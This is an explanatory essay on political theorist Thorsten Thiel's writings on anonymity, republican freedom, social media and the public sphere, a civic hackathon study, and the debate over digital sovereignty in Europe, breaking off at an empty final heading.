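# Thorsten Thiel on digital sovereignty, democracy and AI governance

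## Republican theory and the defence of anonymity, to 2017

Thorsten Thiel is a German political theorist who studies what digital technology does to democracy. He is Professor of Democracy Promotion and Digital Policy at the University of Erfurt and has written, mostly in German, on anonymity, digital sovereignty, artificial intelligence and the public sphere, meaning the media, places and practices through which citizens learn of common affairs and argue about them. (The investor Peter Thiel is a different person.)

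Thiel studied political science, sociology and economic and social history at RWTH Aachen University, according to the University of Erfurt, then wrote a doctoral thesis in Berlin on democracy in the European Union. He next held a postdoctoral post at the Frankfurt research cluster "The Formation of Normative Orders". From 2013 to 2017 he coordinated a Leibniz research network on crises in a globalised world, and from 2017 he led the group on democracy and digitalisation at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin. He moved to Erfurt in October 2022, though the Weizenbaum Institute's page *Prof. Dr. Thorsten Thiel* still lists him as an associate researcher.

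Until about 2014, Thiel's main publications dealt with Europe, Hannah Arendt and opposition, not computers. He later based his case against data collection on a theory of freedom from that period.

### Republicanism and dissent

Republicanism here refers to a tradition of political theory unconnected with any party. Its central claim is that a person is free only if nobody holds arbitrary power over them. The usual example is a slave whose kind master leaves him alone. The slave is still unfree because the master could interfere at any time.

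Heinze, in a review of *Hölzing*, describes two strands of the republican tradition. One goes back to Athens and Aristotle and values taking part in politics for its own sake. The other is neo-Roman and centres on independence. Thiel declines to choose between them. In *Anonymität und Demokratie* (2017) he describes modern republicanism as a spectrum from Arendt, for whom freedom exists in acting together with people who differ, to Philip Pettit, the main theorist of freedom as non-domination.

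Thiel's 2012 book *Republikanismus und die Europäische Union* applied this theory to the debate about whether European government is legitimate. Republican ideas developed in city-states, and in *Die Europäische Union* Thiel asked whether ideas with this history can apply to complex modern societies at all, using politics beyond the nation state as the test. Thiel and Volk published *Republikanismus des Dissenses* ("Republicanism of Dissent") in 2016. Summing up the republicanism of both works in 2017, Thiel said its guiding question was what a political order must be like for political dispute to actually happen and for citizens to experience their plurality as real.

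Thiel asks about dispute, where many theories of democracy would ask how citizens come to agree, because he holds that domination never goes away completely. It is a relation between people, not a regime one can overthrow. Citizens can only limit it and force those who dominate them to justify it, which they do by continuing to object. On this view, agreement alone proves little, because people also agree when they have too much to lose by objecting.

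He adds that domination can reduce freedom even when nobody notices or uses it. It arranges people's options in advance, and they adapt. The asymmetry behind it may exist within an institution or come from a social development. His examples of the latter are consumer society and digitalisation.

### Snowden and the new digital order

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, gave journalists documents showing that the agency and its British counterpart GCHQ were collecting communications on a mass scale. One GCHQ programme, Tempora, tapped the fibre-optic cables that carry internet traffic. In his first interview Snowden warned of "turnkey tyranny", a surveillance apparatus that a later government could switch on. Thiel (2017) used the phrase as a title, *Turnkey tyranny*, without explaining it. As with the kindly master in republican theory, the danger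 is that the power exists, even if no one is abusing it.

The chapter is about who gets to impose order on the internet. In the 1990s many people believed that states could not regulate it, because users acted anonymously, copied files for free and sent data across borders without noticing them. Thiel argues that they overlooked indirect forms of control. A state can demand filters or put pressure on intermediary companies. Once those companies had built their business on collecting data, states also wanted access to that data. For Thiel, the important point is that this process has clear winners, who hold positions of power and try to extend them. He sees no use in asking who is ultimately behind it.

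In the chapter, Thiel treats Snowden, Julian Assange and the activist Aaron Swartz as rallying figures, and leaking as one form of dissidence, his word for protest outside the established rules. Opposition works within those rules, through lawsuits, commissions of inquiry and large demonstrations. Thiel finds that both grew at the same time in digital politics, with no shift from opposition to dissidence, and that the lawful groups defended the leakers and used the attention they brought.

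This won the activists considerable public sympathy but much less influence on policy. They helped stop two US copyright bills, SOPA and PIPA, and the international treaty ACTA. Thiel argues that in other cases there was usually no institution with both the power to decide and the ability to respond to public demands. He cites no survey for his claim that the public regards leaking as largely legitimate, and infers it from the debate instead. His argument about missing institutions is better supported, and he has returned to it repeatedly.

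### What anonymity is

Thiel gives his fullest account of anonymity in a 2016 essay in *Menschenrechte digital*, an issue of zeitschrift für menschenrechte. In his 2017 essay, he repeats that analysis and adds the republican argument.

Thiel starts from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who in 1999 defined anonymity as unreachability. In his version, a situation is anonymous when an act is visible but nobody can correctly attribute it to a person and so reach that person, or hold them responsible, outside the situation. Having no name is not the criterion, since a name is only one of many identifying marks. A pseudonym can also provide anonymity, because it lets others address a person they cannot reach.

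Anonymity depends on other people, so it is not a personal trait like eye colour. A mask, for example, helps only if several people could be behind it and bystanders don't pull it off. Even then, anonymity remains an assumption that later events can prove wrong.

Privacy concerns access to information and control over it, while anonymity concerns whether anyone can link an act to an actor. A patient whose doctor knows her name and keeps her file locked away has privacy without anonymity. Someone who shouts through a mask in a public square is anonymous but has no privacy.

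Thiel then distinguishes horizontal anonymity, which is anonymity towards other citizens, above all those who can watch the act, from vertical anonymity, which is anonymity towards states, companies and others with far greater resources. He also distinguishes identification from identifiability. Identification happens in the situation, usually with the person's knowledge, as at a border. Identifiability is the chance that someone will work out the person's identity afterwards, which the person can only guess at. Both distinctions apply at a polling station, where voters identify themselves at the door and then receive a ballot paper that looks like everyone else's, so that neither the neighbours in the room nor the state nor an employer can trace the vote.

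With these distinctions Thiel compares liberal societies in the second half of the twentieth century with the same societies after digitalisation:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Identification by other citizens | Social norms expect it; gatekeepers demand it from anyone addressing a mass audience | Unchanged or falling |
| Identifiability by other citizens | Low, mostly among people in direct contact | Medium and rising |
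| Identification by powerful organisations | In few contexts, mainly by states, and openly | In many contexts, by a growing number of actors |
| Identifiability by powerful organisations | Medium to low, expensive, only for states | Medium to high, cheap, possible in secret |

Thiel thinks the popular picture of the anonymous internet is misleading, because what the bottom two rows describe changed far more than what the top row does. The popular picture comes from the top row. Blogs and Twitter let unnamed people address large audiences, and comment sections feel anonymous.

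Thiel names three causes for the loss of anonymity. The first is technical. Mobile networks transmit identifying data almost constantly, and a few data points are enough to identify a person in records that contain no names. The second is commercial. Data became a product, and apps, streaming and cloud services ask users to register. The third is social. People got used to using their own names and stopped objecting when a service asked for them. States benefit from the data companies collect and add their own demands, such as identity checks in internet cafés. Anonymity had existed because identifying people was expensive and brought little benefit, not because anyone had made it a policy, so when the cost fell, hardly anything protected it.

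### A demonstrator, before and after

Thiel mentions the case of a demonstrator in a single clause. A friend marching beside her in the crowd knows who she is, while the police see one face among thousands. In 1985 she could count on staying anonymous to them, because identifying her afterwards would have taken a lot of work, and no company had a reason to try.

A woman considering whether to join a march in 2016 carries a phone that sends data to the network. A stranger can photograph her and run the picture through FindFace, a Russian app that matched street photographs against a database of faces. If she posts about the march on Facebook, the platform's real-name rule ties her name to her opinion. Any of these can end her anonymity weeks later without her knowing. She therefore has to guess whether she will be identified before deciding whether to go, and some people in her position will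 stay at home.

A theory that counts interferences cannot account for those who stay at home, because nobody has interfered with them. Thiel therefore prefers a theory that looks at the capacity to interfere. Republicans can object to the collection of data before anyone misuses it, and even when the user has agreed to it. People often accept a company's profiling because the alternative is to stay out of a public sphere that runs on private infrastructure, and Thiel does not think consent under that sort of pressure settles the matter. This seems the most useful part of his argument, since it applies to companies as well as states.

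Thiel also argues that anonymity can help people act together, pointing to the Occupy protests, where ties were loose and partly anonymous. Because he thinks anonymity does more than protect individuals, he is wary of defending it as a branch of privacy. An individual's wish for protection tends to lose when weighed against a collective need such as security. If anonymity is part of how a public forms its opinions, the choice is between two collective goods.

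Thiel arrives at republicanism by eliminating the alternatives rather quickly. Liberal theories, he says, can criticise an overly powerful state, but they treat politics as adding up individual preferences and lack the concepts to describe how opinions form in public. Radical democrats welcome anonymity, but only as a means of resistance. Deliberative theorists, who think democracy depends on the exchange of reasons, expect people to stand behind their arguments in person. He allows, however, that deliberative theory could accommodate anonymity if it drew finer distinctions. He also gives little support for the step from surveillance to self-censorship, which both essays treat as plausible without citing any measurement of it.

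### Why not simply a right to anonymity?

In May 2015 David Kaye, the UN special rapporteur on freedom of expression, stressed the importance of encryption and anonymity for privacy and free speech in a report to the Human Rights Council. Although Thiel defends anonymity, he argues in the zeitschrift für menschenrechte against relying on a legal right to it.

Thiel doubts that a general right to anonymity would work, first because anonymity was not abolished by any single decision and so cannot be restored by creating one legal right. He supports duties for intermediaries and legal protection in particular settings, such as patient surveys, but expects a general right to remain symbolic. He also fears that such a right would turn anonymity from a feature of shared situations into an individual privilege, which whoever controls the protected spaces could grant on conditions. He adds that only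 nation states could enforce the right. To do so they would have to monitor data flows, and they might fragment the network and strengthen the controllers.

He would prefer transnational bodies that can respond to public debate and take binding decisions. Following the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, he wants them to work through markets, social norms and technical architecture as well as law. He does not explain how anyone would found such a body, and a year later *Turnkey tyranny* still described a field that lacked them.

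A later German ruling suggests that Thiel partly underestimated the courts. In January 2022 the Federal Court of Justice decided a case about Facebook's real-name rule. Cornils (2024), in *Anonymität, Pseudonymität und Meinungsfreiheit*, quotes its finding that the network must not force users to appear under their real names. But the court let Facebook ask for the name at registration, so the ruling protected what Thiel calls horizontal anonymity, between users, but not vertical anonymity towards the company.

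### Abuse

The usual objection to anonymity is that people behave worse when nobody can hold them to account. Thiel calls this the disinhibition thesis and cites Brodnig's *Der unsichtbare Mensch* (2014) as an example from the debate about hate speech and trolling. The same worry led Thomas de Maizière, then Germany's interior minister, to start a debate about a "ban on masks" for the internet.

Thiel contrasts this with the sincerity thesis, which holds that people speak more honestly and less partially when they are out of reach of the powerful. He finds evidence for both, depending on the context, and concludes that anonymity has no value in the abstract, so one has to ask in which settings a democracy needs it.

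That is a fair reply to anyone who wants to abolish anonymity, but it is less help to the person receiving the threats. Thiel can say that trolling is horizontal while the serious losses are vertical, but the two dimensions can't be separated when a victim needs someone with vertical power to find the sender. Neither essay has much on manipulation, such as one operator posing as hundreds of citizens.

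The political theorist Hans Asenbaum explored this side of the problem further in the 2018 article *Anonymity and Democracy*. Asenbaum treats anonymity as a way of performing an identity, since people who hide their face or drop their legal name can appear in public as someone else. The resulting freedoms come in opposed pairs: inclusion and exclusion, subversion and submission, honesty and deception. Like Thiel, Asenbaum refuses to call anonymity good or bad in itself. But Asenbaum focuses mainly on what anonymous people can do, which makes deception part of the account from the start, whereas Thiel focuses mainly on who can identify them and has more to offer on companies and data.

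### Digital identity, 2024

In a later chapter on anonymity, Thiel (2021) still found no cogent idea in public debate for how to counter the trend towards identification, and again called for more political and institutional thinking.

In 2024 he returned to the subject with Susanne Kailitz in a chapter on digital identity and civil rights for *Visions*, a Bertelsmann Stiftung series for general readers. They open with the *New Yorker* cartoon he had used in 2016, in which one dog at a computer tells another that on the internet nobody knows you're a dog. They repeat his earlier concerns that people communicate anonymously less and less, that minorities often need protected settings to find a voice, and that strong identity regimes are often a mark of authoritarian states. They add that governments seem more willing to test new identification methods on migrants than on their own citizens.

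Thiel now accepts the case for identification more than he used to. A state has to know that it is dealing with the right person when it counts votes, pays benefits or levies taxes. Public debate also depends on people knowing whether they are talking to a human or a machine, and whether an account is authentic, whether or not it carries a real name. This partly fills the gap on manipulation.

Thiel's remedy has also shifted. In 2017 he faulted technical and legal proposals for concentrating on helping individuals communicate anonymously. In their 2024 chapter, he and Kailitz ask for identity systems that let citizens decide when to be identifiable, pseudonymous or fully anonymous, which is much closer to the individual solution he had criticised. They insist that nobody should be pressured to be identifiable all the time, but they name no institution that would stop employers, platforms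 or governments from applying that pressure, though a short overview for a general audience may not be the place for a theory of institutions.

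## The digital constellation and the public sphere, 2017 to 2026

Thiel attributes the decline of anonymity to cheap technology, business models, habit and the demands of states. At the Weizenbaum Institute, he and two colleagues, Sebastian Berg and Niklas Rakowski, developed this kind of explanation into a general approach. They call it the digital constellation, meaning the interplay of technical possibilities, economic incentives, regulation and social use through which digital technology affects politics.

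The term alludes to the "postnational constellation" that the philosopher Jürgen Habermas described in the late 1990s. Democracy had developed within the nation state, and globalisation was changing the conditions it relied on. In *The Digital Constellation* (2020), the English version of a German article from the same year, Berg, Rakowski and Thiel argue that digitalisation calls for a similar rethinking.

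They think political scientists had mostly reduced digitalisation to the internet, asking whether online communication helps citizens take part or drives them apart. That leaves out automation and the analysis of large data sets. Sociologists had looked at society as a whole, but had given politics only a small role. Armin Nassehi, for example, argues that digital technology solves a problem that existed long before computers, the complexity of modern society. On his account no central authority can steer such a society, so governments can only react cautiously.

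Berg and colleagues object that this turns politics into a by-product. Anyone who asks how a democracy should decide has to assume that collective decisions can change something. This is their stated premise, so it won't persuade a reader who shares Nassehi's doubts.

Their case against technological determinism is stronger. A technology makes certain actions possible, but how people use it depends on their situation and on politics, which also influences which technologies they develop. Their best example is microtargeting, the tailoring of campaign messages to small groups of voters, which has developed differently in the United States and Germany. They attribute the difference to political culture, the choices of political elites and the law.

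### Three levels and four questions

Berg and colleagues distinguish three levels. The bottom level consists of the properties of digital technology. Once information exists as data, people can archive it, send it through networks and process it automatically. The middle level consists of affordances, which are what a technology makes easier or harder for a particular user to do. One example is communication from many people to many others. The top level consists of social arrangements that have become fairly stable, such as today's platform economy.

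To study a case, they ask which technical factors matter, what possibilities these open up, how politics in turn shapes the technology, and which practices people come to take for granted. The ranking of posts on a social network is a simple example. The network stores what each user clicks on and can predict which posts that user will react to, so it can show everyone a different front page. Whether it does so, and for what purpose, depends on how the company earns its money and what the law allows. A network funded by advertising has reason to favour posts that provoke reactions. Politicians notice this and write such posts, and after a few years parties employ staff for the job and journalists quote the results as public opinion. The algorithm is only one cause of this outcome, since a legislator, a party or a newsroom could have acted differently along the way.

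Berg and colleagues use political representation as their own example. Parties such as Italy's Five Star Movement are organised much like platforms and raise their members' expectations of a direct say. Campaigns also collect data on citizens and infer what they want without asking them. Berg and colleagues argue that both trends reward politicians who claim to carry out a popular will that already exists. This suits populists and weakens parliaments, where representatives are supposed to work through disagreements. Discontent with representation is older than the internet and made people willing to experiment.

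This is plausible, but the article makes no comparison of its own that would show how much of the populist style comes from digital media. The approach offers no way to measure this either. When Thiel returned to it in 2022 with Berg and Daniel Staemmler, the three described it as a guide for thinking rather than a full theory. It works well as a checklist against one-sided explanations, but it doesn't weight the factors, and it is hard to say what finding would count against it.

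Thiel has kept to the basic idea. In *Online Lecture*, the University of Erfurt's announcement of a talk he was due to give on 30 September 2026, the organisers write that he does not treat digitalisation as a single, uniform force.

### Who speaks for whom at a hackathon

Berg and Thiel's *Widerstand und die Formierung von Ordnung in der digitalen Konstellation* (2019) extended the study of digital resistance beyond hacktivism to include protests over internet policy and the building of alternative infrastructures. In 2020, groups with similar technical skills were working with the German government.

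#WirVsVirus ("us versus the virus") was an online hackathon, an event where teams build prototypes, usually of software, in a limited time. It took place from 20 to 22 March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. Eight civic tech organisations, which use technology to involve citizens in public affairs, ran it as "The Hackathon of the Federal Government". Thiel and four co-authors published a study of it in German, *Civic Hackathons und der Formwandel der Demokratie* (Berg, Clute-Simon and colleagues, 2021). *Innovating Democracy?* (Thiel, Berg and colleagues, 2023) is a thoroughly revised English version.

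Thiel and colleagues ask who gets to speak for whom at such events, whereas most earlier research had focused on how many people they include. They use the political theorist Michael Saward's idea of the "representative claim", in which someone presents a person or group as standing for something and an audience accepts or rejects the claim. For Saward, this can count as representation without an election. The researchers analysed documents and videos, interviewed seven people and used the organisers' own survey of 1,022 participants and mentors.

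The organisers' claim to speak for a civil society that wanted to help was the most successful. The Federal Chancellery accepted it within days. It helped that the organisers and the Chancellery already knew each other. Most of the organisers came from the Berlin civic tech scene, and an interviewee from the Chancellery described them as people the office knew to be very reliable.

Ordinary participants had much less control over what happened to their claims. They and the federal ministries submitted more than 2,000 problems. The organisers selected 809 of these and grouped them into 48 challenges, and teams then submitted about 1,500 proposals. The organisers had planned a public vote but dropped it after participants objected that well-known entrants would have an advantage. Instead, some 700 mentors, experts and ministry staff narrowed the proposals to 197, and 20 winners were chosen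 from the recommendations of a 48-member jury. The jurors did not deliberate together. One of them said that an event involving the Chancellery would perhaps avoid putting "the most controversial things in the spotlight".

The software also affected how people took part. Teams worked on Slack, a chat service divided into channels, and had little contact with one another. There was no channel for discussing the wider social problems of the pandemic. People could also submit a problem for strangers to solve, so the experience behind it was easily lost. Thiel and colleagues conclude that the event was open to suggestions, but the organisers kept most of the power to decide.

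The documents support this conclusion well, because the selection rules are on record. The evidence about participants' experience is thinner. Five of the seven interviewees were organisers, officials or jurors, and the survey, in which a large share of participants described solidarity and a sense of being able to act, came from the organisers. The authors also hope to learn about civic hackathons in general from this one, but it may not be typical, because it was put together in less than a week, in an emergency and through personal contacts. They concede that other groups could not simply copy it.

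### Social media and Habermas

Social networks shape what whole societies can discuss, much as Slack channels shaped what the hackathon's volunteers could discuss over a weekend. Thiel returns here to Habermas's first major book, *The Structural Transformation of the Public Sphere* (1962). Habermas described how private citizens once came together to debate public affairs, and how commercial mass media later turned them into an audience of consumers.

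In *Social Media and the Digital Structural Transformation of the Public Sphere*, a 2022 article for a special issue of *Theory, Culture & Society* on Habermas, Thiel and the sociologist Philipp Staab ask what remains of this theory. They keep Habermas's starting point in political economy, which is that understanding a public sphere requires looking at who owns the media and how the owners make money.

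Staab and Thiel link three features of social networks. The networks operate in what they call proprietary markets, where a company owns the marketplace itself and so sets the terms for everyone in it. The company can also observe and steer what users do, which they call digital-behavioural control. Finally, the audience is "singularised", meaning that each user gets an individual selection, whereas a newspaper gave all its readers the same front page.

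Unlike Habermas, who held that commercial media made people passive, Staab and Thiel argue that social media activate citizens politically, but on terms that put commercial interests first. They call this "privatisation without privatism", where privatism means citizens' retreat into private life. A network that sells advertising needs its users to keep reading and posting, and political anger keeps them doing both.

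This creates a difficulty for Thiel's own republicanism, which relies on citizens who keep objecting. On social media they object constantly, but in a setting that a company has designed for profit. Frequent political activity therefore does not prove that citizens have any power to contest decisions.

Habermas updated his theory in the same issue. He also worries about platforms, but pays more attention to what happens when every user can become an author. Review of Democracy's *Digital Fragmentation. Habermas on the New Structural Transformation of the Public Sphere* (2023) explains his concern that people now address the public in a style they once kept for private letters, and no longer feel obliged to justify their views to fellow citizens, even on matters of the common good. Staab and Thiel's focus on business models has the advantage that a parliament can regulate these more easily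 than the way people write.

The political theorist Simone Chambers offers a rival explanation, which Patberg reports in *What is Social Media's Place in Democracy?* (2025). Chambers holds that the public sphere is fragmenting because certain political actors pursue polarising strategies, not because of digitalisation, and that regulation will therefore have trouble fixing the problem. If so, fragmentation should vary between countries with the same platforms according to how their politicians behave. The contrast between American and German microtargeting fits that expectation, although it concerns campaign methods and not fragmentation. Thiel could answer that politicians polarise more readily where platforms reward it. Deciding between the two explanations would take comparisons across countries and platforms as well as theory.

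Patberg also has his own objection to the debate, and he names Thiel as part of it. In a 2023 reply to Habermas, Thiel had argued that new laws would not be enough and called for new forms of public data governance and for digital public infrastructures. Patberg thinks such proposals are premature because nobody has settled what social media are supposed to do for democracy. They can inform citizens, let them deliberate, help activists organise, or support voting and representation, and a design that serves one of these purposes may harm another. Patberg himself favours strengthening people at the margins of politics so that they can force an issue onto the agenda of parliaments and governments.

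The objection is fair, because a publicly owned network still needs a rule for ranking posts, and public ownership doesn't supply one. Thiel's republicanism suggests an answer close to Patberg's, since anyone who prizes the power to contest decisions has good reason to favour outsiders with a grievance.

### The public as an infrastructure

Thiel explains the idea behind his proposal in an undated interview with Aarhus University, where he says one of the most urgent tasks today is to "understand the public as an ...". He wants theorists to look also at the technical and organisational systems that debate depends on. They usually picture the public as an actor that confronts the state, or as an abstract space for debate.

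His reason is that digital infrastructures are much easier to change than earlier ones. A company can change overnight what millions of people see, and few of them will know, whereas a city needs years to rebuild a market square and residents can see the work. This adds to the power of whoever builds and controls the system, but it also makes that power easier to recognise. Thiel is hopeful that citizens can have a say in how the digital environment changes, and he wants researchers, journalists and officials to make them aware of that.

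For platform governance, this shifts attention from individual posts to the design of the system. Deleting an unlawful post doesn't change how the platform ranks posts. The republican argument about the kindly master also applies here, because a company that ranks posts fairly today could stop tomorrow without asking anyone. Patberg cites a similar argument by Ugur Aytac, who holds that social media companies dominate their users, partly because many citizens have no real choice but to use the services. Thiel says less about who would run a public alternative or how it would attract users from existing networks. A state that owned the infrastructure of debate would also hold the kind of power that republicans fear.

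### The Digital Services Act and media vouchers

The European Union has so far relied mainly on law. Its Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU to explain their moderation decisions, assess the risks they pose to society and handle complaints. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for breaking transparency rules.

No statement by Thiel on the Act has turned up, though he may well have made one. In HIIG's *Between accusations of censorship and platform power* (July 2026), the legal scholars Matthias C. Kettemann and Wolfgang Schulz defend the Act against the charge of censorship and argue that it limits the power of private platforms. They also warn that platforms may delete lawful posts as a precaution, because they face harsher penalties for leaving unlawful posts up than for deleting lawful ones. Another danger they see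 is that the duty to manage risks may turn social conflicts into technical compliance work for companies and auditors.

Judging by the general position he takes elsewhere, Thiel would probably welcome a user's right to challenge a deletion but find it insufficient, because the platforms would still own and design the systems.

His view on media vouchers is just as hard to establish. On 29 May 2024 he discussed a "Democracy Pass" with Björn Staschen, Tabea Rößner and Wiebke Loosen on a panel at re:publica, a Berlin conference on digital society. The University of Erfurt describes the pass as voucher funding for media companies but does not report what Thiel said about it. In a voucher scheme, citizens decide which media receive public money. That could help newsrooms survive, but platforms would still control which of the newsrooms' articles people see.

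## Digital sovereignty and the European project, 2019 to 2026

European governments often invoke "digital sovereignty" when the question is who should control public digital infrastructure. The term is contested, and refers to the capacity of states, companies or individuals to decide for themselves in digital matters. In its July 2020 programme for the EU Council presidency, the German government said it wanted to make digital sovereignty a "leitmotiv" of European digital policy.

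Thiel had been writing about sovereignty and digital networks since 2014, and from 2019 he wrote about them with Julia Pohle of the WZB Berlin Social Science Center. In *Digital sovereignty* (2020), their main article on the subject, Pohle and Thiel ask how a concept that many people had written off in the 1990s became so popular.

The sixteenth-century French philosopher Jean Bodin understood sovereignty as the ruler's authority to make final decisions. Jean-Jacques Rousseau later moved that authority from the monarch to the people. Today the word mainly means a state's independence from other states and its supreme power within its territory. In a democracy it also includes the people's authority over themselves. All these meanings presuppose a territory, so they are awkward to apply to a network where a message between two German cities may cross several borders.

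### How the state came back

Pohle and Thiel describe two ideas that challenged state authority over the internet. The first is cyber exceptionalism, the view that the digital world differs in kind from everything before it and so needs its own rules. John Perry Barlow's "Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace" (1996) is the best-known statement of this view. Cyber exceptionalists, mostly libertarians, argued that national jurisdictions cannot deal with global networks and that legislatures are slower than technology.

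Pohle and Thiel reply that the internet never developed outside the law and relied on public research from the start. Commercialisation reduced anonymity and also gave states many more points at which to intervene.

The other idea was multi-stakeholder internet governance, which became influential from about 2000. Its supporters wanted the people and organisations directly affected by the internet to run it together, openly and by consensus, with governments in a lesser role. Some governments insisted that binding decisions belonged with intergovernmental bodies. The many parallel forums also became hard to coordinate, especially once they moved from technical questions to political ones. Pohle and Thiel conclude that the model works for non-binding coordination. This is disappointing for Thiel, who in 2016 had wanted transnational bodies that could make binding decisions.

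Pohle and Thiel give two reasons for the return of sovereignty. The first is corporate power. Large platforms create markets and organise public communication, and voters have few ways of holding them to account, so they call many of these platforms "quasi-sovereign". The second is the reaction to Snowden's disclosures. Demands grew for exclusive national control over communications and data, although one might have expected criticism of concentrated power in general.

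### Routing, clouds and literacy

Pohle and Thiel sort the demands made in the name of digital sovereignty by whose self-determination they are supposed to strengthen.

The most prominent demands concern the state. China was the first country to develop a doctrine of state sovereignty over the digital sphere, and Russia and others adapted it, while Western states mostly justified their demands on security grounds. A typical measure is data localisation, which requires companies to store or process data within a certain area. Pohle and Thiel's European example is Schengen routing, a proposal by Deutsche Telekom to send data between two points in Europe without using exchange points elsewhere. It failed for lack of political support. Critics feared that such rules would break the internet into national segments. Pohle and Thiel add that advocates of localisation often have other motives they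 rarely state, such as easier access to data for their own police and intelligence services, or income for local providers.

Schengen routing also shows a difficulty with sovereignty from a republican point of view. It might have kept an email away from a foreign agency, but it would not have limited what a European agency could do with the same email, so the sender could still have been subject to domination.

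A second group of demands concerns the economy. In 2019 France and Germany announced Gaia-X, a project to connect small and medium-sized European cloud providers through a shared standard so that together they could compete with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Even before it started, critics called it overambitious and too state-driven. People in different countries often judge such measures differently. Politicians and scholars in India speak of digital colonialism by Western companies, whereas American officials and businesses tend to call the countermeasures digital protectionism.

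The third group, especially strong in Germany, concerns individuals. Here sovereignty means people's ability to act deliberately and independently when they use technology. The German research ministry set up a fund for "Human-Technology-Interaction for Digital Sovereignty", based on the idea that digital literacy includes a critical attitude to technology and one's own data. Pohle and Thiel are wary of this as government policy because it often treats citizens as consumers, and talk of protecting users may hide measures that mainly serve security or business.

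Lawo, Stevens and Berkholz (2025), in *Three actors, eight models*, object that researchers usually study states, companies and individuals separately. They assume, as a simplification, that each actor either has digital sovereignty or lacks it, and examine the power relations between the actors in each of the eight resulting combinations. Considering the actors together is useful because a gain for one can help or harm another. A state strengthens its citizens when it enforces data protection, but not when it stores everyone's data domestically for the police.

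### A way of speaking

Since the demands differ so much, Pohle and Thiel treat digital sovereignty as a discursive practice, a way of speaking that shapes what political actors can demand and justify, instead of looking for the correct definition. They distinguish this practice from a fixed legal status. People who use the term usually say what ought to happen and rarely describe powers that anyone already has.

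A minister who presents support for domestic cloud companies as a subsidy invites questions about cost and about which firms will benefit. If the minister presents the same plan as a matter of sovereignty, the debate is about the country's self-determination, and opponents have to explain why they are against self-determination.

Later research supports this reading. Adler‐Nissen and Eggeling (2024), in *The Discursive Struggle for Digital Sovereignty*, studied Gaia-X and found no single understanding of the term in the EU. Wenzelburger (2024), in *Sending Signals or Building Bridges*, adds that the term seems useful mainly within the EU's decision-making system, where it gives different actors a common denominator, and less for persuading the wider public. The term's vagueness makes it well suited to providing that common denominator.

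Pohle and Thiel conclude that democracies need procedures that make sovereign power itself accountable, "in order to truly democratise digital sovereignty". They argue that placing large companies under the authority of democratic states is not enough, because digital sovereignty reaches deep into people's lives and often involves building infrastructures of control. They also refuse to equate it with liberal and democratic values. They don't describe any accountability procedures or say what a parliament should do.

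### "Gewollte Kontrolle?"

Thiel (2020) is much more critical of the term in *Gewollte Kontrolle?* (roughly "Intended Control?"), an essay he wrote alone in the same year for a special issue of the foreign policy magazine *Internationale Politik*. He calls the revival of sovereignty both wrong and unnecessary.

He accepts much of the diagnosis. Advocates of sovereignty, he says, are responding to four sources of dependence:

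- States depend on private companies, above all the big platforms, whose services have become infrastructure.
- Everyone depends on layers of technology, from cables and data storage to software and patents, and a few firms and regions increasingly control their production.
- Countries have unequal influence on how technology develops. Snowden's documents showed that some governments are willing to use that advantage.
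- Digital technology has become part of daily routines, and habit and emotional design make it hard to give up.

Thiel rejects the conclusion that Europe therefore needs sovereignty. He argues that in the history of political ideas, the concept stands for centralising power to deal with the uncertainties of a plural society. It identifies who gives the orders, and calling it "digital" or "European" does not turn it into openness or the rule of law.

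Thiel finds it odd to make sovereignty the goal of the European project, which grew out of the wish to overcome national sovereignty, particularly as earlier attempts to proclaim a sovereignty above the member states set off serious crises. This objection is weaker than it looks, because the founders of the European Community wanted to restrain states that had fought one another, and their reasons don't obviously count against joint action towards companies in California. Thiel would have to show that common control over technology harms integration, but he offers only the historical parallel.

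His next objection concerns Germany's leading role. European sovereignty needs a large market, so its supporters seem to be presenting ordinary industrial policy as a matter of values. German position papers also blur the line between Germany and Europe. Thiel says that other member states therefore see the project less as democratisation than as a bid for hegemony. He cites no survey or foreign debate for this, apart from a remark that the French use the term more cautiously.

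Thiel's best objection is that anyone who wants sovereignty over public communication must first make it possible to intervene in it, and can only then try to make the intervention democratic. He cites the years from 2000 to 2010, when a narrower debate about sovereignty and security had already increased the number of points at which states and private parties could observe or interfere. By his republican standard, the capacity to intervene already reduces citizens' freedom, even if democratic controls are promised for later.

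Thiel proposes an active digital policy in place of sovereignty, with the republican aim of keeping political space structurally open. The policy does not require full autonomy, and it gives social and institutional conditions about as much weight as technical and economic ones. The essay is only a few pages long, and he doesn't say which laws or bodies would follow from the policy.

### Reject it or democratise it?

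Thiel called the revival of sovereignty wrong and, in the same year, asked for its democratisation in an article with Pohle. The two positions seem at odds, and part of the explanation may be that Pohle is more sympathetic to the term. In *The European Strive for Digital Sovereignty* (2023), she sees European efforts as more than protectionism. She reads them as an early stage in the search for a new vision of the internet after the promise of a free and open network had failed. Yet she too doubts that a concept associated with control and authority can support a democratic vision.

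The two texts also have more in common than their tone suggests. In both, Thiel denies that more control by itself makes a state more democratic. They differ on whether democrats should try to improve the concept of digital sovereignty or look for a better one.

In the chapter *Digitale Souveränität*, Pohle and Thiel (2021) stay close to the essay. They acknowledge the economic and structural reasons for wanting more self-determination, but call the present use of the term "digital sovereignty" a "Kurzschluss" (a short circuit in the reasoning), especially when progressive groups adopt it. They also sketch how such groups could argue more directly for democracy and the common good.

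By 2024 Thiel no longer argues against the term. In *Digital Infrastructures and Sovereignty* (2024), a paper in the same Bertelsmann series as their chapter on digital identity, Thiel and Kailitz take digital sovereignty as the established name for concerns about both the state's capacity to act and the autonomy of individuals and society. They see three difficulties for the state. Complete independence would be enormously expensive. Network effects, which make a service more valuable the more people use it, have helped American companies to dominate. And governments too often treat state control as democratisation, a point Thiel had made four years earlier.

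Thiel and Kailitz want individuals to have "voice" and "exit". Voice means that people can object to an infrastructure and get it changed, and exit means that they have alternatives. Open-source software can help, but it still runs over somebody's network, so they also want the law to secure rights of use. These demands are more practical than anything in the 2020 texts, because one can ask whether any cloud service lets its users complain effectively and leave.

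Thiel seems to have settled on using the term while disputing what governments infer from it. In his interview with Aarhus University, he says that digitalisation reopens the old question of how to combine individual autonomy with collective self-determination. The earlier answer relied on the territorial state and formal laws, and he thinks people are still working out how to preserve the freedom it gave them. However, the 2024 paper and the interview address general audiences, and he may have seen no point in arguing over the word there.

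### The case for sovereignty

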